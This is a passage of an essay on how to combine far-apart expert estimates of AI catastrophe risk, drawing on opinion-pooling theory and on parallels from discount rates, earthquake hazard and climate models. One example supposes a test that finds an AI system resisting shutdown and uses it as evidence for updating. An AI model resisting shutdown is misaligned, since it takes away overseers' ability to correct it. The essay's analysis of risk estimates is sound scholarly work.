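*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes combining opinions about basic claims first, then using the results to calculate probabilities for claims that depend on the basic ones. To apply this to AI risk, a listener has to decide which claims are basic.

In the earlier four-step example, the concerned forecaster gives each step a 67% chance and the sceptic gives each 18.6%. If the steps are basic, the listener averages the two probabilities for each step to get 42.7%, then raises that to the fourth power to get an overall estimate of 3.3%. If the basic question is which forecaster's world model is right, the listener averages their overall estimates of 20% and 0.12% to get 10.1%.

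Both calculations use only arithmetic averages. Averaging each step separately treats the steps as unrelated, which allows for mixed cases such as rapid progress with a strong response from society. This is reasonable if a person's answer to one question tells us little about whether they are right on the others. But if the answers follow from a general outlook, as the evidence about the camps suggests, averaging the steps separately splits up the models that the listener is trying to compare.

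### Does the evidence support only one credence?

The idea that forecasters are trying to find an ideal weight, or an ideal estimate of risk, assumes that there is one to find. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness, the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational response. Permissivism is the view that rational people can respond to the same evidence differently. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, define permissivism about credences as the view that more than one credence in a claim can be rational given the same evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, argue that the usual arguments for uniqueness either misunderstand permissivism or assume what they are meant to prove.

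If uniqueness is true and two people put the risk at 0.12% and 20% on the same evidence, at most one of them has responded to it perfectly. Uniqueness therefore supports the noisy-readings view's assumption that there is a single correct estimate. But uniqueness doesn't show that people's errors balance out in log-odds, or even that both people have made an error. If one of them is exactly right and a listener can't tell which, the arithmetic pool is still the correct choice.

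If permissivism is true, the same evidence can allow more than one rational credence. Both people could then be rational, and the noisy-readings view may have no single target, so the log-odds pool would be at most a compromise between their estimates. The case for treating world models as rival hypotheses is unaffected, because it concerns which model is true, and whether people can control advanced AI is a fact about the world.

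### Peers who disagree about a whole outlook

Philosophers also ask how far a person should move towards the view of someone they consider an *epistemic peer*, roughly someone with the same evidence who is equally good at judging it. In an example by David Christensen, which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should now be equally confident in the two answers. Nobody should average them and conclude that the share is $44, although averaging would be sensible if two thermometers read 43 and 45 degrees.

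The philosopher Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the *equal weight view*. Suppose that, before thinking about a question, you estimate how likely you are to be right if you and a friend disagree about it. Elga argues that you should keep that estimate once you do disagree. If the friend is your peer, that estimate should be 50%.

Elga supports this with an example in which you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. If you were 70% sure of being right each time you disagreed, you would eventually become almost certain that you were the better judge. That would be absurd, because your only evidence would be that your friend kept disagreeing with you.

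Thomas Kelly initially argued that a person who has judged the evidence correctly can keep their opinion even when a peer disagrees, which is known as the *right reasons view*. He later argued that the response should depend on all the evidence, including how strongly the disagreement suggests a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that the equal weight view supports a pool with fixed, equal weights, while Kelly's later view requires weights that can vary from case to case.

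These views mostly concern how much weight each estimate gets, not which kind of average to use. If exactly one of two answers is right, as with the bill, equal weights lead to an arithmetic average. But *Beyond linear conciliation* argues that people can also move towards a peer's view with a nonlinear average, which avoids some formal problems of arithmetic averaging, such as making independent claims dependent. Giving the other camp equal weight therefore doesn't settle the choice between 10.1% and 1.7%.

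Peers are also hard to identify when people disagree about a whole outlook. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. To judge Beth's reliability fairly, Ann would have to set aside her own views on all these questions. Elga thinks this would leave Ann with no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so she could not use the equal weight view to decide how much to change her mind.

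The AI risk camps are in a similar position. They disagree about how much to trust multi-step theoretical arguments and how quickly the world can change. A sceptic who sets aside their own views on these questions has little left to help them judge whether a concerned forecaster reasons well about AI. A good record on short-term questions helps only if it predicts good judgement about unprecedented ones, and the camps may disagree about whether it does.

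An outsider with no settled outlook and no reason to think either camp more reliable can instead treat the two as equally likely to have the right model. This gives each camp equal weight in an arithmetic pool.

Elga also points out that the people we count as peers on controversial questions tend to agree with us already on related ones. Forecasters who follow the equal weight view would therefore move mostly towards others in their own camp. Estimates within each camp would become more alike, but the gap between the camps would stay largely unchanged, even if every forecaster took other people's views into account.

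## What follows when the estimates fall into two camps

Suppose that 11 of 22 forecasters say 0.12% and the other 11 say 20%. Someone who treats the estimates as readings of one quantity, with independent and normally distributed errors, will estimate that quantity at 1.7%, the midpoint in log-odds. With a flat prior, they will be 95% sure that it lies between about 0.6% and 5%, a range that contains none of the forecasters' estimates.

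The estimates are evidence against this model. The normal curve that fits them best has a standard deviation of 2.67 in log-odds. It would put about two thirds of the estimates, or about 15 of the 22, between 0.12% and 20%. None fall there, and if the curve were right, the chance of that would be roughly one in 100 billion. Real camps are more spread out, so a single curve fits them less badly, but the more clearly the estimates divide, the less reason there is to trust a narrow answer in the middle.

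### Allowing for very large errors

If errors follow a normal curve, the evidence favours a shared value between the two groups' estimates, with both groups somewhat wrong. This is because a normal curve makes two moderate errors much more probable than one huge one. If the shared value were 20%, the sceptics' error would be 5.34 in log-odds and the concerned group's would be zero. If it were 1.7%, each group's error would be 2.67.

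However, a forecaster who reasons from a mistaken world model could be wrong by a very large amount. *Heavy-tailed* error curves allow for this. A common one is the Cauchy curve, which looks like a normal curve in the middle but falls much more slowly at the edges. Its width is set by a number called the scale, and half of all errors are smaller than that number. With a scale of 1, about 12% of errors are larger than 5.34. A normal curve that also has half of its errors below 1 has a standard deviation of 1.48, and only about one in 3,000 of its errors is larger than 5.34.

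Switching from the normal curve to the Cauchy curve reverses the comparison. Under the normal curve, the two readings in the running example are 26 times as probable if the shared value is 1.7% as they are if it is 20%. Under the Cauchy curve, they are 2.2 times as probable if the shared value is either 20% or 0.12% as they are if it is 1.7%.

Dharmadhikari and Joag-Dev (1985), in *Examples of Nonunique Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, give the exact rule for two readings with Cauchy errors. Let m be the midpoint between the readings, Δ half the distance between them and c the scale. If Δ is no larger than c, the most plausible shared value is m. If Δ is larger than c, there are two equally plausible values, at

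m ± √(Δ² − c²)

For the running pair, m is −4.055 and Δ is 2.67, so the answer has two peaks whenever the scale is below 2.67. With a scale of 1, the square root is 2.47 and the peaks are at −6.53 and −1.58 in log-odds, or 0.15% and 17%. Each peak is close to one camp's estimate but shifted slightly towards the other's.

| Scale of the errors | Most plausible shared values | Height of the peaks, compared with the height at 1.7% |
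|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13% and 19% | 7.6 times |
| 1 | 0.15% and 17% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 0.30% and 9.2% | 1.09 times |
| 3 | 1.7% | The same |

With a flat prior and Cauchy errors of scale 1, the listener should give only a 20% chance that the shared value is between 0.5% and 5%. With normal errors that have the same interquartile range, the chance would be 74%. The listener's credence in a catastrophe therefore differs too, at 10.3% with Cauchy errors and 2.8% with normal ones.

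Extra readings don't make the values between the two peaks more probable either. If all 22 forecasters make independent Cauchy errors with a scale of 1, the peaks stay at 0.15% and 17% but become about 10,000 times as high as the middle, and the credence is about 8.5%. With normal errors, extra readings would bring the credence ever closer to 1.7%. So a listener who treats the estimates as noisy readings of one quantity, but allows for an occasional enormous error, ends up with something very like two rival hypotheses.

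Whether there are two peaks depends on the assumed error curve as well as on the estimates. A normal curve always produces a single peak, however far apart two estimates are. Dharmadhikari and Joag-Dev describe a curve with a sharp point at zero that puts a peak exactly on each estimate whenever the two differ. The listener can't tell from two estimates which curve is right, so they have to decide how common huge errors are among people who forecast AI risk.

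### Which side a heavy-tailed model favours

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on conflicting sources of information. Models based on normal distributions usually produce a compromise, which may conflict with every source. Heavy-tailed models typically favour one source and increasingly discount the other as the conflict becomes extreme.

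Suppose a listener estimates the risk at 20%, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and then hears a second person's estimate. The table shows the most plausible shared value if the second person's errors follow the same normal distribution, and if they follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1.

| Second estimate | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 12.9% |
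| 2% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.12% | 1.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.0012% | 0.17% | 16.9% |

With normal errors, a more extreme low second estimate always lowers the listener's answer further, as in a log-odds pool. With Cauchy errors, a second estimate of 2% has more influence than one of 0.12%, because the listener is more likely to suspect a mistake as the estimate becomes more extreme.

The listener favours 20% here only because they gave the other person's errors the heavier tails. A sceptic could give the heavier tails to the 20% estimate's errors and discount it instead. If both estimates have the same error curve, the two peaks are equally high and only other information can favour one over the other.

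One possible source is the listener's prior. A listener whose prior is normal in log-odds, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 3, finds 17% about nine times as plausible as 0.15% before hearing any estimates. If the prior is instead centred on 0.09% with a standard deviation of 2, the listener finds 0.15% about 39 times as plausible as 17%. When the estimates have heavy-tailed errors, the choice between the two figures depends mostly on the prior.

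The number of people in each camp can also break the tie. If the forecasters' errors are independent and follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, each additional forecaster who says 0.12% makes that value 29 times as plausible relative to 20%. Twelve sceptics against ten concerned forecasters would favour 0.12% by about 870 to one. Such a strong conclusion from a majority of two would be reasonable only if the errors were independent, which is unlikely within a camp. O'Hagan and Pericchi also caution that the proofs cover much simpler models than statisticians routinely use.

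### Counting people or weighting camps

Suppose that three sceptics put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and three concerned forecasters put it at 10%, 20% and 40%. If the members of each camp share a world model, their differences may come mostly from errors in working out what that model implies, while the two camps disagree about which model is right. This suggests using one averaging method within each camp and another to combine the camps.

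Pooling log-odds within each camp gives 0.10% for the sceptics and 20.9% for the concerned group. The arithmetic average of the two is 10.5%. The table compares this average with the results of two methods that ignore the camps, and shows what happens when each sceptic is joined by people who repeat that sceptic's estimate.

| Method | Three sceptics | Each sceptic counted twice | Each sceptic counted ten times |
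|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds within camps, arithmetic average between them | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Log-odds pool of everyone | 1.6% | 0.64% | 0.17% |
| Arithmetic pool of everyone | 11.9% | 8.0% | 2.5% |

Adding the copies lowers both pools that count each person separately, although the copies provide no new information. The arithmetic pool avoids the log-odds pool's extreme sensitivity to low estimates, but it is just as vulnerable to many people repeating the same estimate.

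How we average the estimates within each camp matters much less than how we combine the two camps. Also using arithmetic averages within the camps would raise the total from 10.5% to 11.9%, whereas pooling the two camps' figures in log-odds would lower it from 10.5% to 1.6%.

Additional sceptics are seldom exact copies, and someone who works through the same model independently may catch mistakes that others missed. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, work out how much such people should add. They consider polarised experts, who fall into clusters. Errors are correlated inside each cluster and independent between clusters. The most accurate combination first averages each cluster, then averages the results with weights proportional to 1/a, where

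a = c + (v − c) / n

Here n is the number of people in the cluster, v is each person's average squared error, and c is the part of that error that the whole cluster shares. Adding people shrinks the second term but does not change c.

Suppose there are 30 sceptics and three concerned forecasters, all equally accurate as individuals. If members of a camp share no errors, the sceptics get 91% of the weight, as in a head count. If half of each person's squared error is common to their camp, the sceptics get 56%. If the shared portion is four fifths, they get 52%.

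Abels and colleagues' weights minimise the error in estimating a shared quantity, so they don't represent how likely each world model is to be true. When the camps are rival hypotheses, each model counts once however many people hold it, and the number of people matters only as evidence for the model. Agreement among thirty people is some evidence for a model if they reached it independently, but much weaker evidence if most of them learned it from the others.

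### Where one camp ends and another begins

This method stops the larger camp from dominating the answer, but somebody has to decide who belongs to which camp. In the example, the person at 1% is almost equally far in log-odds from the sceptic at 0.1% (2.31) and the concerned forecaster at 10% (2.40). If we move that person into the concerned camp, the sceptics' figure becomes 0.03%, the concerned camp's becomes 10.5%, and the average of the two falls by about half, from 10.5% to 5.3%.

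A similar problem arises on social media, where a small group can make a claim seem popular by posting it in thousands of slightly different forms. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, 2026) design ways to weight posts so that these near-copies don't give the claim extra weight. Their simplest rule groups equivalent posts into classes, gives every class the same total weight, and divides that weight equally among its members. If we treat the two camps as classes, each camp gets half the weight and each forecaster a sixth. If every sceptic is then counted twice, each copy gets a twelfth, and the concerned forecasters still have half the weight between them.

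Berriaud and colleagues argue that no cut-off can reliably separate duplicates from independent posts, because AI can now produce anything from a close paraphrase to a loosely related argument. Their full method averages the weights over many cut-offs, but it still needs a measure of how far apart two posts are. They don't specify the measure, asking only that people choose it transparently and agree on it.

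For the six forecasters, the pooled risk depends largely on how we measure the distance between their estimates. If we count two people as equivalent when their estimates are within 2 units of log-odds, the three concerned forecasters form one class and each sceptic forms a separate class. Weighting these four classes equally gives a pooled risk of 5.5%. If we instead count people as equivalent when their estimates are within five percentage points, the sceptics form one class and the concerned forecasters form three. The same weighting then gives a pooled risk of 17.5%.

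Neither measure is very good, because a camp is a group of people who share a world model, and people can reach similar numbers for unrelated reasons. A better method would compare forecasters' answers to many related questions, or the arguments and sources they rely on. Even then, somebody has to choose the questions and decide how much each one matters.

Equal weighting also makes the pooled risk depend on how the camps are divided. Some sceptics think that institutions will adapt slowly to AI, and others that killing every human would be very hard. If we count these as two camps and weight all three equally, the concerned camp's share drops from a half to a third and the pooled risk from 10.5% to 7.0%. If we split the concerned camp in two instead, the pooled risk rises to 14.0%. Yet describing a view in more detail doesn't make it more likely to be right. When one world model turns out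 to have two versions, they should share the credence that the listener gave to the original. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable starting point for a particular list of models, but a listener should not recalculate them each time somebody lengthens the list.

Sorting people into camps takes judgement, which is a serious objection to any precise figure but not a reason to prefer the simpler pools. Those pools also rest on judgements about who shares a world model. A log-odds pool of all six people treats them as one camp whose members differ only by error, while an arithmetic pool treats them as six separate camps with equal weight. Neither suits six people who plainly divide into two groups, even if the membership of one of them is in doubt.

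### Choosing the weights

Once the camps are fixed, the answer is nearly proportional to the weight on the higher one:

| Weight on the concerned camp | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 75% | 15.7% |

When the estimates are averaged arithmetically, lowering the sceptics' already low figure hardly changes the result. A listener who wants a better answer would therefore learn more by examining whether the concerned camp's world model is right than by asking whether the sceptics mean 0.1% or 0.01%.

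The best justification for how much weight to give each model would be its record on questions where the two models' predictions differed, but the questions resolved so far have not favoured either camp. A listener can also reasonably judge the arguments directly, for instance by checking whether a model explains things its supporters did not build it to explain, or how many doubtful steps it relies on. Two careful listeners may still reach quite different weights this way.

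Correcting for duplication can't show which camp's model is more plausible. Berriaud and colleagues point out that their weights don't account for how good a post is, and leave that to a separate step. Likewise, giving two camps equal weight prevents the larger one from dominating because of its size, but provides no evidence that their models are equally plausible.

### How stable the answer is

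Two people can have the same credence for different reasons. Suppose one person has seen a bent coin land heads in 30 of 100 tosses, and another has seen it land heads in 3 of 10. If each estimates the chance of heads from the share of tosses so far, both say 30%. After one more head, the first person moves to 30.7% and the second to 36.4%. Philosophers call the first person's credence more *resilient*, meaning that new information tends to move it less.

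A 10% risk estimate that everyone shares can be more resilient than one reached by averaging 0.12% and 20%. Someone who holds the average would move to 0.12% or 20% on learning which world model is right. If everyone uses one world model and agrees that it implies 10%, their estimate can't shift in this way.

Toby Ord gives an example in which this difference has large effects. Two experts estimate the chance that an institution will fail in any given year. One says 10% and the other 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of failure in the first year is then the arithmetic average, 5.05%.

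Now suppose the institution survives for ten years. The first expert gave this a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. The second gave it 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the first expert falls from 50% to

34.9 / (34.9 + 99.0) = 26%

and the chance of failure in the next year falls to 2.7%. Neither expert has changed their mind.

| Years without failure | Weight on the expert who said 10% | Chance of failure in the next year |
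|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

If both experts had said 5.05%, the chance would still be 5.05% after 50 years.

This means a listener can't use the first year's average for later years. At a constant 5.05% a year, the institution would have a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. The two experts' estimates imply a 45% chance, almost entirely because the second expert may be right.

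Ord used the example to ask how long the institution should be expected to last. A constant 5.05% a year gives about 20 years. The log-odds pool of the two estimates, about 1%, gives about 100 years. But if the first expert is right, the expected lifetime is 10 years, and if the second is right it is 1,000, so the average is 505. A constant annual probability of 0.198% would produce this figure, but that is far below the correct probability for the first year, so no single number gives both the first-year risk and the expected lifetime.

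### What would move the camp weights

For AI risk, we can't expect uneventful years to show so quickly which camp is right. If the concerned camp's 20% were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe would lower its weight only from 50% to 49.3%. If most of the danger comes after AI systems become much more capable, quiet years before then are even weaker evidence, because both camps expected them.

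Other evidence could do more. Suppose a listener gives each camp in the running pair equal weight, so their credence in a catastrophe is 10.06%. The chance that a planned test will find an AI system resisting shutdown is 60% under the concerned model and 20% under the sceptical model. If the test finds it, the weight on the concerned model rises to 75% and the credence to 15.0%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 33% and the credence to 6.7%. The listener knows beforehand that the test will change their credence, but not in which direction. They expect the first result 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and the average of the two credences, weighted by those chances, is again 10.06%.

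Now suppose both models give a 95% chance that AI systems will be much better at mathematics in a year. If this happens, we multiply both weights by 0.95, so their ratio and the credence stay the same. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so even dramatic progress that both camps thought very unlikely would leave their disagreement unchanged if they had given it the same probability.

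Evidence can also change the risk each model implies. If both camps had thought a treaty equally likely, and it halved the risk under both models, the credence would fall from 10.06% to 5.03% without any change in the weights. A listener should track changes in the weights separately from changes in the risks, because the same news might raise the weight on the concerned model while lowering the risk under it.

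A credence that could change a lot may still not change for years. The best question the Forecasting Research Institute found in its study of the two camps was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The weights also won't change if each camp explains every result after the fact, so a listener needs to know what each model predicts before the result comes in.

### When to report two numbers

In the discussion of Ord's example, Jaime Sevilla argued that a forecaster should still combine everything into one probability. On this view, someone who has to act now and can't learn more should act on their best estimate, however they arrived at it. The spread of opinion would matter if they could gather more information.

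An average risk estimate alone doesn't show whether it is worth paying for research into which world model is right. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and fully prevents a loss of 100. At a risk of 10.06%, the expected loss is 10.06, so the precaution is worth buying whether everyone agrees on 10.06% or it is the average of 0.12% and 20%. Now suppose that research could first establish which model is right. With the split estimate, there is an even chance that the buyer could skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of 0.12. The average cost falls from 5 to 2.56, so the research is worth up to 2.44. If everyone already agrees on one model, there is nothing for the research to settle.

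Reporting both numbers also helps readers who would weight them differently more than an average would. Given 0.12% and 20%, a reader who thinks the concerned model has a one-in-four chance of being right can calculate a risk of 5.1%. Nobody can recover the two estimates from an average of 10%, which could equally come from a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 90% chance that it is impossible. As the institution example shows, any question about a series of years also requires the separate estimates.

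However, someone who reports only "0.12% or 20%" has not given a credence, and readers may assume equal weights. A fuller report would be "20% if the concerned model is right, 0.12% if the sceptical one is, and I give the concerned model a 50% chance". It could also include what would change the weight, such as "My overall estimate would rise to 15% if the test finds resistance to shutdown, and fall to 7% if it doesn't." Writing "between 0.12% and 20%" is worse than either report, because people tend to read a range as a best guess in the middle with a margin on each side, and here neither camp believes the middle values.

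A combined estimate can be stable even when the individual estimates are far apart. One participant in the discussion with Sevilla imagined several forecasters asked whether a government will adopt an unusual policy. If a senior official says 90% and everyone else says 1%, the official probably has information the others lack. A listener could then estimate close to 90% and have little reason to expect further news to change that. With AI risk, neither camp has the official's obvious advantage.

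Reporting two numbers can also mislead if the estimates form one broad hump. The median and a few percentiles then describe them better than a figure from each end. Two figures are most useful when each comes from a world model its supporters can describe, and the two models lead to different predictions about something people will be able to observe.

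## The same dispute over discount rates, earthquakes and climate models

Economists, earthquake engineers and climate scientists have all had to turn a spread of expert estimates into a single figure, and people in each field have disagreed about whether to treat the estimates as rival possibilities or as imperfect estimates of one value. Unlike forecasters of an AI catastrophe, they have at least some observations to compare with the estimates, or will have them eventually.

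### Discount rates

A *discount rate* converts a future cost or benefit into its value today. A pound received in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% a year as at 5%. The choice of rate therefore greatly affects how much it seems worth spending now to prevent climate damage in the distant future.

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate people should use for climate projects. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. He averaged the *discount factors*, which are the present values of a future pound at each rate, rather than the rates themselves.

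Suppose one economist says 1% and another says 7%. A pound in 100 years is worth 36.8p today at the first rate and 0.09p at the second, for an average of 18.4p. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same value. At 4%, the average of the two rates, the pound would be worth only 1.8p. The equivalent constant rate is 4.0% over one year, 2.8% over 30 years and 1.2% over 400 years, because the 7% rate contributes less to the average value as the period grows. The arithmetic is the same as in Toby Ord's example of the institution that may fail in any year.

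Weitzman's method gives a discount rate of 4.00% for one year, 3.29% for 30 years, 2.41% for 100 years and 1.27% for 400 years, even if every economist believes in a constant rate. Freeman and Groom (2014), who report these figures in *Positively gamma discounting*, argue that the method is appropriate only for some interpretations of the economists' answers. Weitzman asked what "real interest rate" should be used, which sounds like a request for a forecast. But the question was about climate change, so some economists may have answered with an ethical view about what people owe to future generations.

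If the answers are ethical views, surveying more economists measures the disagreement more accurately but does not reduce it. Freeman and Groom think Weitzman's average is defensible in this case, though contentious. One justification is that if the economists traded in a market, the patient ones would determine the long-term rate. Majority voting would instead select the median answer, and the rate would not have to fall over time.

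If the answers are forecasts, each one equals the average future interest rate plus an error. Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The rate for a period of H years is then

R(H) = r̄ − σ²H / (2n)

where r̄ is the average answer and n is the number of economists. The last term shrinks as n grows, because more forecasts leave less doubt about the true rate. The curve that Freeman and Groom fitted to the answers has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. With 2,160 independent forecasts, even the 400-year rate would be less than a hundredth of a percentage point below the average.

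Economists' errors are not independent, so Freeman and Groom also tried treating the whole survey as equivalent to as few as 12 independent forecasts. The 400-year rate was then 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The table shows the effect on the present value of several long-term costs and benefits.

| Cost or benefit | Weitzman's method | 12 independent forecasts |
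|---|---|---|
| Damage from one more ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 |
| First phase of the HS2 railway in Britain | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion |
| Decommissioning 19 closed British nuclear power stations | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion |
| The same decommissioning, 50 years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion |

The estimated harm from carbon emissions is therefore three times as high under one interpretation of the same answers as under the other. With 12 independent forecasts, every value is within 10% of the value at a constant discount rate of 4%.

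However, forecasts do not always lead to the flatter rates. Suppose each economist's forecast comes from a different theory of the economy, only one theory is right, and a planner gives each theory equal weight. The expected value of a future pound is then the average of the discount factors, which is Weitzman's formula. So the planner needs to know both that the economists were forecasting and whether their errors would cancel out.

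Another objection is that no social preferences within the standard economic framework generally support the formula, or the rule it rests on of maximising expected present value, as Gollier (2016) shows in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*. Freeman and Groom's forecasting version uses the same rule, so this objection applies to both interpretations.

If the economists were forecasting, rather than expressing ethical views, people will eventually be able to check their answers against actual interest rates, but too late for most of the decisions that depend on them. Weitzman did not ask respondents how they reached their answers, so Freeman and Groom could not tell who was forecasting and who was expressing an ethical view, or estimate how strongly the errors were correlated. A follow-up question might have helped with both.

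### Earthquake hazard

*Seismic hazard* is the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength within a given period. To calculate it, analysts need a model of where and how often earthquakes happen and a *ground-motion model*, which predicts how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake. Experts disagree about both, so analysts use a *logic tree*, a diagram in which each branch represents one option and has a weight. Each complete path through the tree produces its own estimate of the hazard.

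Analysts can summarise these estimates with their weighted average, called the *mean hazard*, or with a percentile, which earthquake engineers call a *fractile*. Suppose ten paths have equal weight. Nine put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 10,000, and one puts it at 1 in 100. The median and the 85th percentile are both 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 920.

This choice came into open dispute in 2005. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer supported percentiles, while Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean, as did Musson in *Against fractiles* (2005). Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, describe the two positions as irreconcilable. Supporters of the mean hold that the hazard is the single probability obtained by combining all the paths with the law of total probability. They believe that using percentiles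 means abandoning probabilistic reasoning.

Marzocchi and colleagues side with those who use the whole distribution, and use coins to explain why. Tim has two biased coins, with a 30% and a 40% chance of heads. Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If somebody picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, 54% of tosses will land heads in the long run. But if one unknown person tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, and never 54%. The ground at a site is like the second case, because whichever model is best for this year will also be best for next year.

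This shows that the mean is a poor estimate of the long-run frequency, but it can still be the right credence for a single event. Someone betting on the first toss should use 54%, even if every later toss uses the same coin. To bet on a series of tosses, they would need the full distribution, just as answering questions about the institution's later years required both experts' estimates. Marzocchi and colleagues also warn that scientists who compare only the mean with past earthquakes may reject a reliable model.

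Taking the mean also requires the weights to be probabilities, and earthquake engineers disagree about whether they are. The law of total probability applies only if the branches exclude one another and cover every possibility. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that real trees meet these requirements. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) point out in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* that adding models makes the tree more complete but also makes it more likely that two branches overlap, so that analysts count the same idea twice.

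Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a model as "true". On this view, a branch's weight is the probability that its model is the one that should be used. At most one model can be the best to use, so the branches are mutually exclusive even if every model is partly wrong.

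But under this reply, the law of total probability requires the chance of dangerous shaking *if a given model is the best available*, which may differ from the chance the model gives. The best of five flawed models could still underestimate the hazard. An analyst who averages the models' outputs is assuming that whichever model is best is also accurate.

The manual for OpenQuake, a program that calculates seismic hazard, describes the debate about branches and weights as still intense. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees* lets users treat a weight as either a degree of confidence or a probability, and the program can calculate both the mean and percentiles.

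Earthquake records could in principle show which models are right, but they are too short. Zanetti and colleagues note that many cover only a few centuries, while a full test would need thousands of years of data. Suppose one model gives a yearly chance of strong shaking of 1 in 475 and another gives 1 in 1,000. The chance of a century without such shaking is 81% under the first and 90% under the second, so a quiet century would hardly favour either. Even a perfect record would not settle whether to report the mean or a percentile, since that depends on how the figure will be used.

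### Climate models

Climate scientists have had much more data. They drew on 23 models from 16 institutions for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways to interpret such a collection.

One interpretation, *truth plus error*, applies the noise model to climate, so the average of the models should be close to the truth. The other, which climate scientists call *statistically indistinguishable*, treats every model as a possible version of the real climate. The real climate's position among the models would not set it apart from them, so it may lie anywhere in their range, not just near the average. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) takes both definitions from a 2010 IPCC expert meeting.

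These interpretations differ on how adding models affects uncertainty. Under the truth-plus-error interpretation, uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of models. If the truth is indistinguishable from the models, extra models define the range more clearly but do not narrow it. Knutti and colleagues think the first few extra models may improve a projection, but that a very large number should not bring unlimited confidence when the models rely on the same knowledge and often share code.

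The choice greatly affects estimates of *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. James Annan calculated a 90% range from the models under each interpretation on julesandjames (2010), the blog he shares with Julia Hargreaves. The range is 2.7°C to 3.4°C under the truth plus error interpretation and 2.1°C to 4.4°C under the indistinguishable one.

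The narrow range comes from counting how many models fall on each side of the truth. If each of 20 models is equally likely to be above or below the truth, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that between 7 and 13 of them are above it. The truth would therefore probably lie between the seventh-lowest and seventh-highest estimates, however far the others extend.

Annan considers this result absurd. Model builders do not know the truth, so they cannot scatter their models evenly around it. Truth plus error also implies that scientists could make almost perfect predictions by building enough models and averaging them, without any new theory or observations. An indistinguishable set is easier to explain, because it only requires that scientists build models that reflect their honest but uncertain beliefs, and that their uncertainty is about as large as their actual mistakes.

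### What the climate tests found

Knutti and colleagues compared the models' simulated temperatures for the present climate with observations. Averaging the models reduced the typical error, but nearly all of the improvement came from the first five models, and after ten the error hardly changed. With 22 models, the error was two to three times as large as it would have been if the models' errors were independent. Averaging even an infinite number of similar models would leave about half of a single model's error.

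By Clemen and Winkler's formula, that remaining half implies a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors, so no number of such models can provide more information than four independent ones.

Annan and Hargreaves tested whether the real climate is indistinguishable from the models. For each place, they ranked the observed value among the models' values. With 20 models there are 21 possible positions, from below all the models to above them all. If the real climate is indistinguishable, each position should come up equally often. If the models cover too narrow a range, the observations should fall in the lowest and highest positions more often than in the others.

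For temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the positions came up almost equally often. The differences were statistically significant but small. The observations fell in the middle slightly too often, which suggests that the range was, if anything, too wide. Annan concluded that weighting the models equally was a reasonable starting point.

One reader of julesandjames objected that observations include natural variation, which could make them differ from the models' average even if the truth-plus-error view were correct. Annan replied that the tests used long-term averages, in which natural variation is much smaller than the models' errors.

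A more serious limitation is that the tests concern the present climate. Scientists had already used many of the same observations to develop their models, so good agreement is less impressive than it looks. Annan acknowledges that the results do not show the models' predictions about the future are good.

Knutti and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy about present temperatures barely correlated with how much warming it predicted. Rainfall predictions from the 11 models that best matched the present climate varied nearly as much as those from 11 models chosen at random. Climate scientists therefore had enough data to conclude that the models' errors were not independent, but not enough to decide which models to weight more heavily when predicting the future. Similarly, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown which AI risk camp is right.

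### What carries over to AI risk

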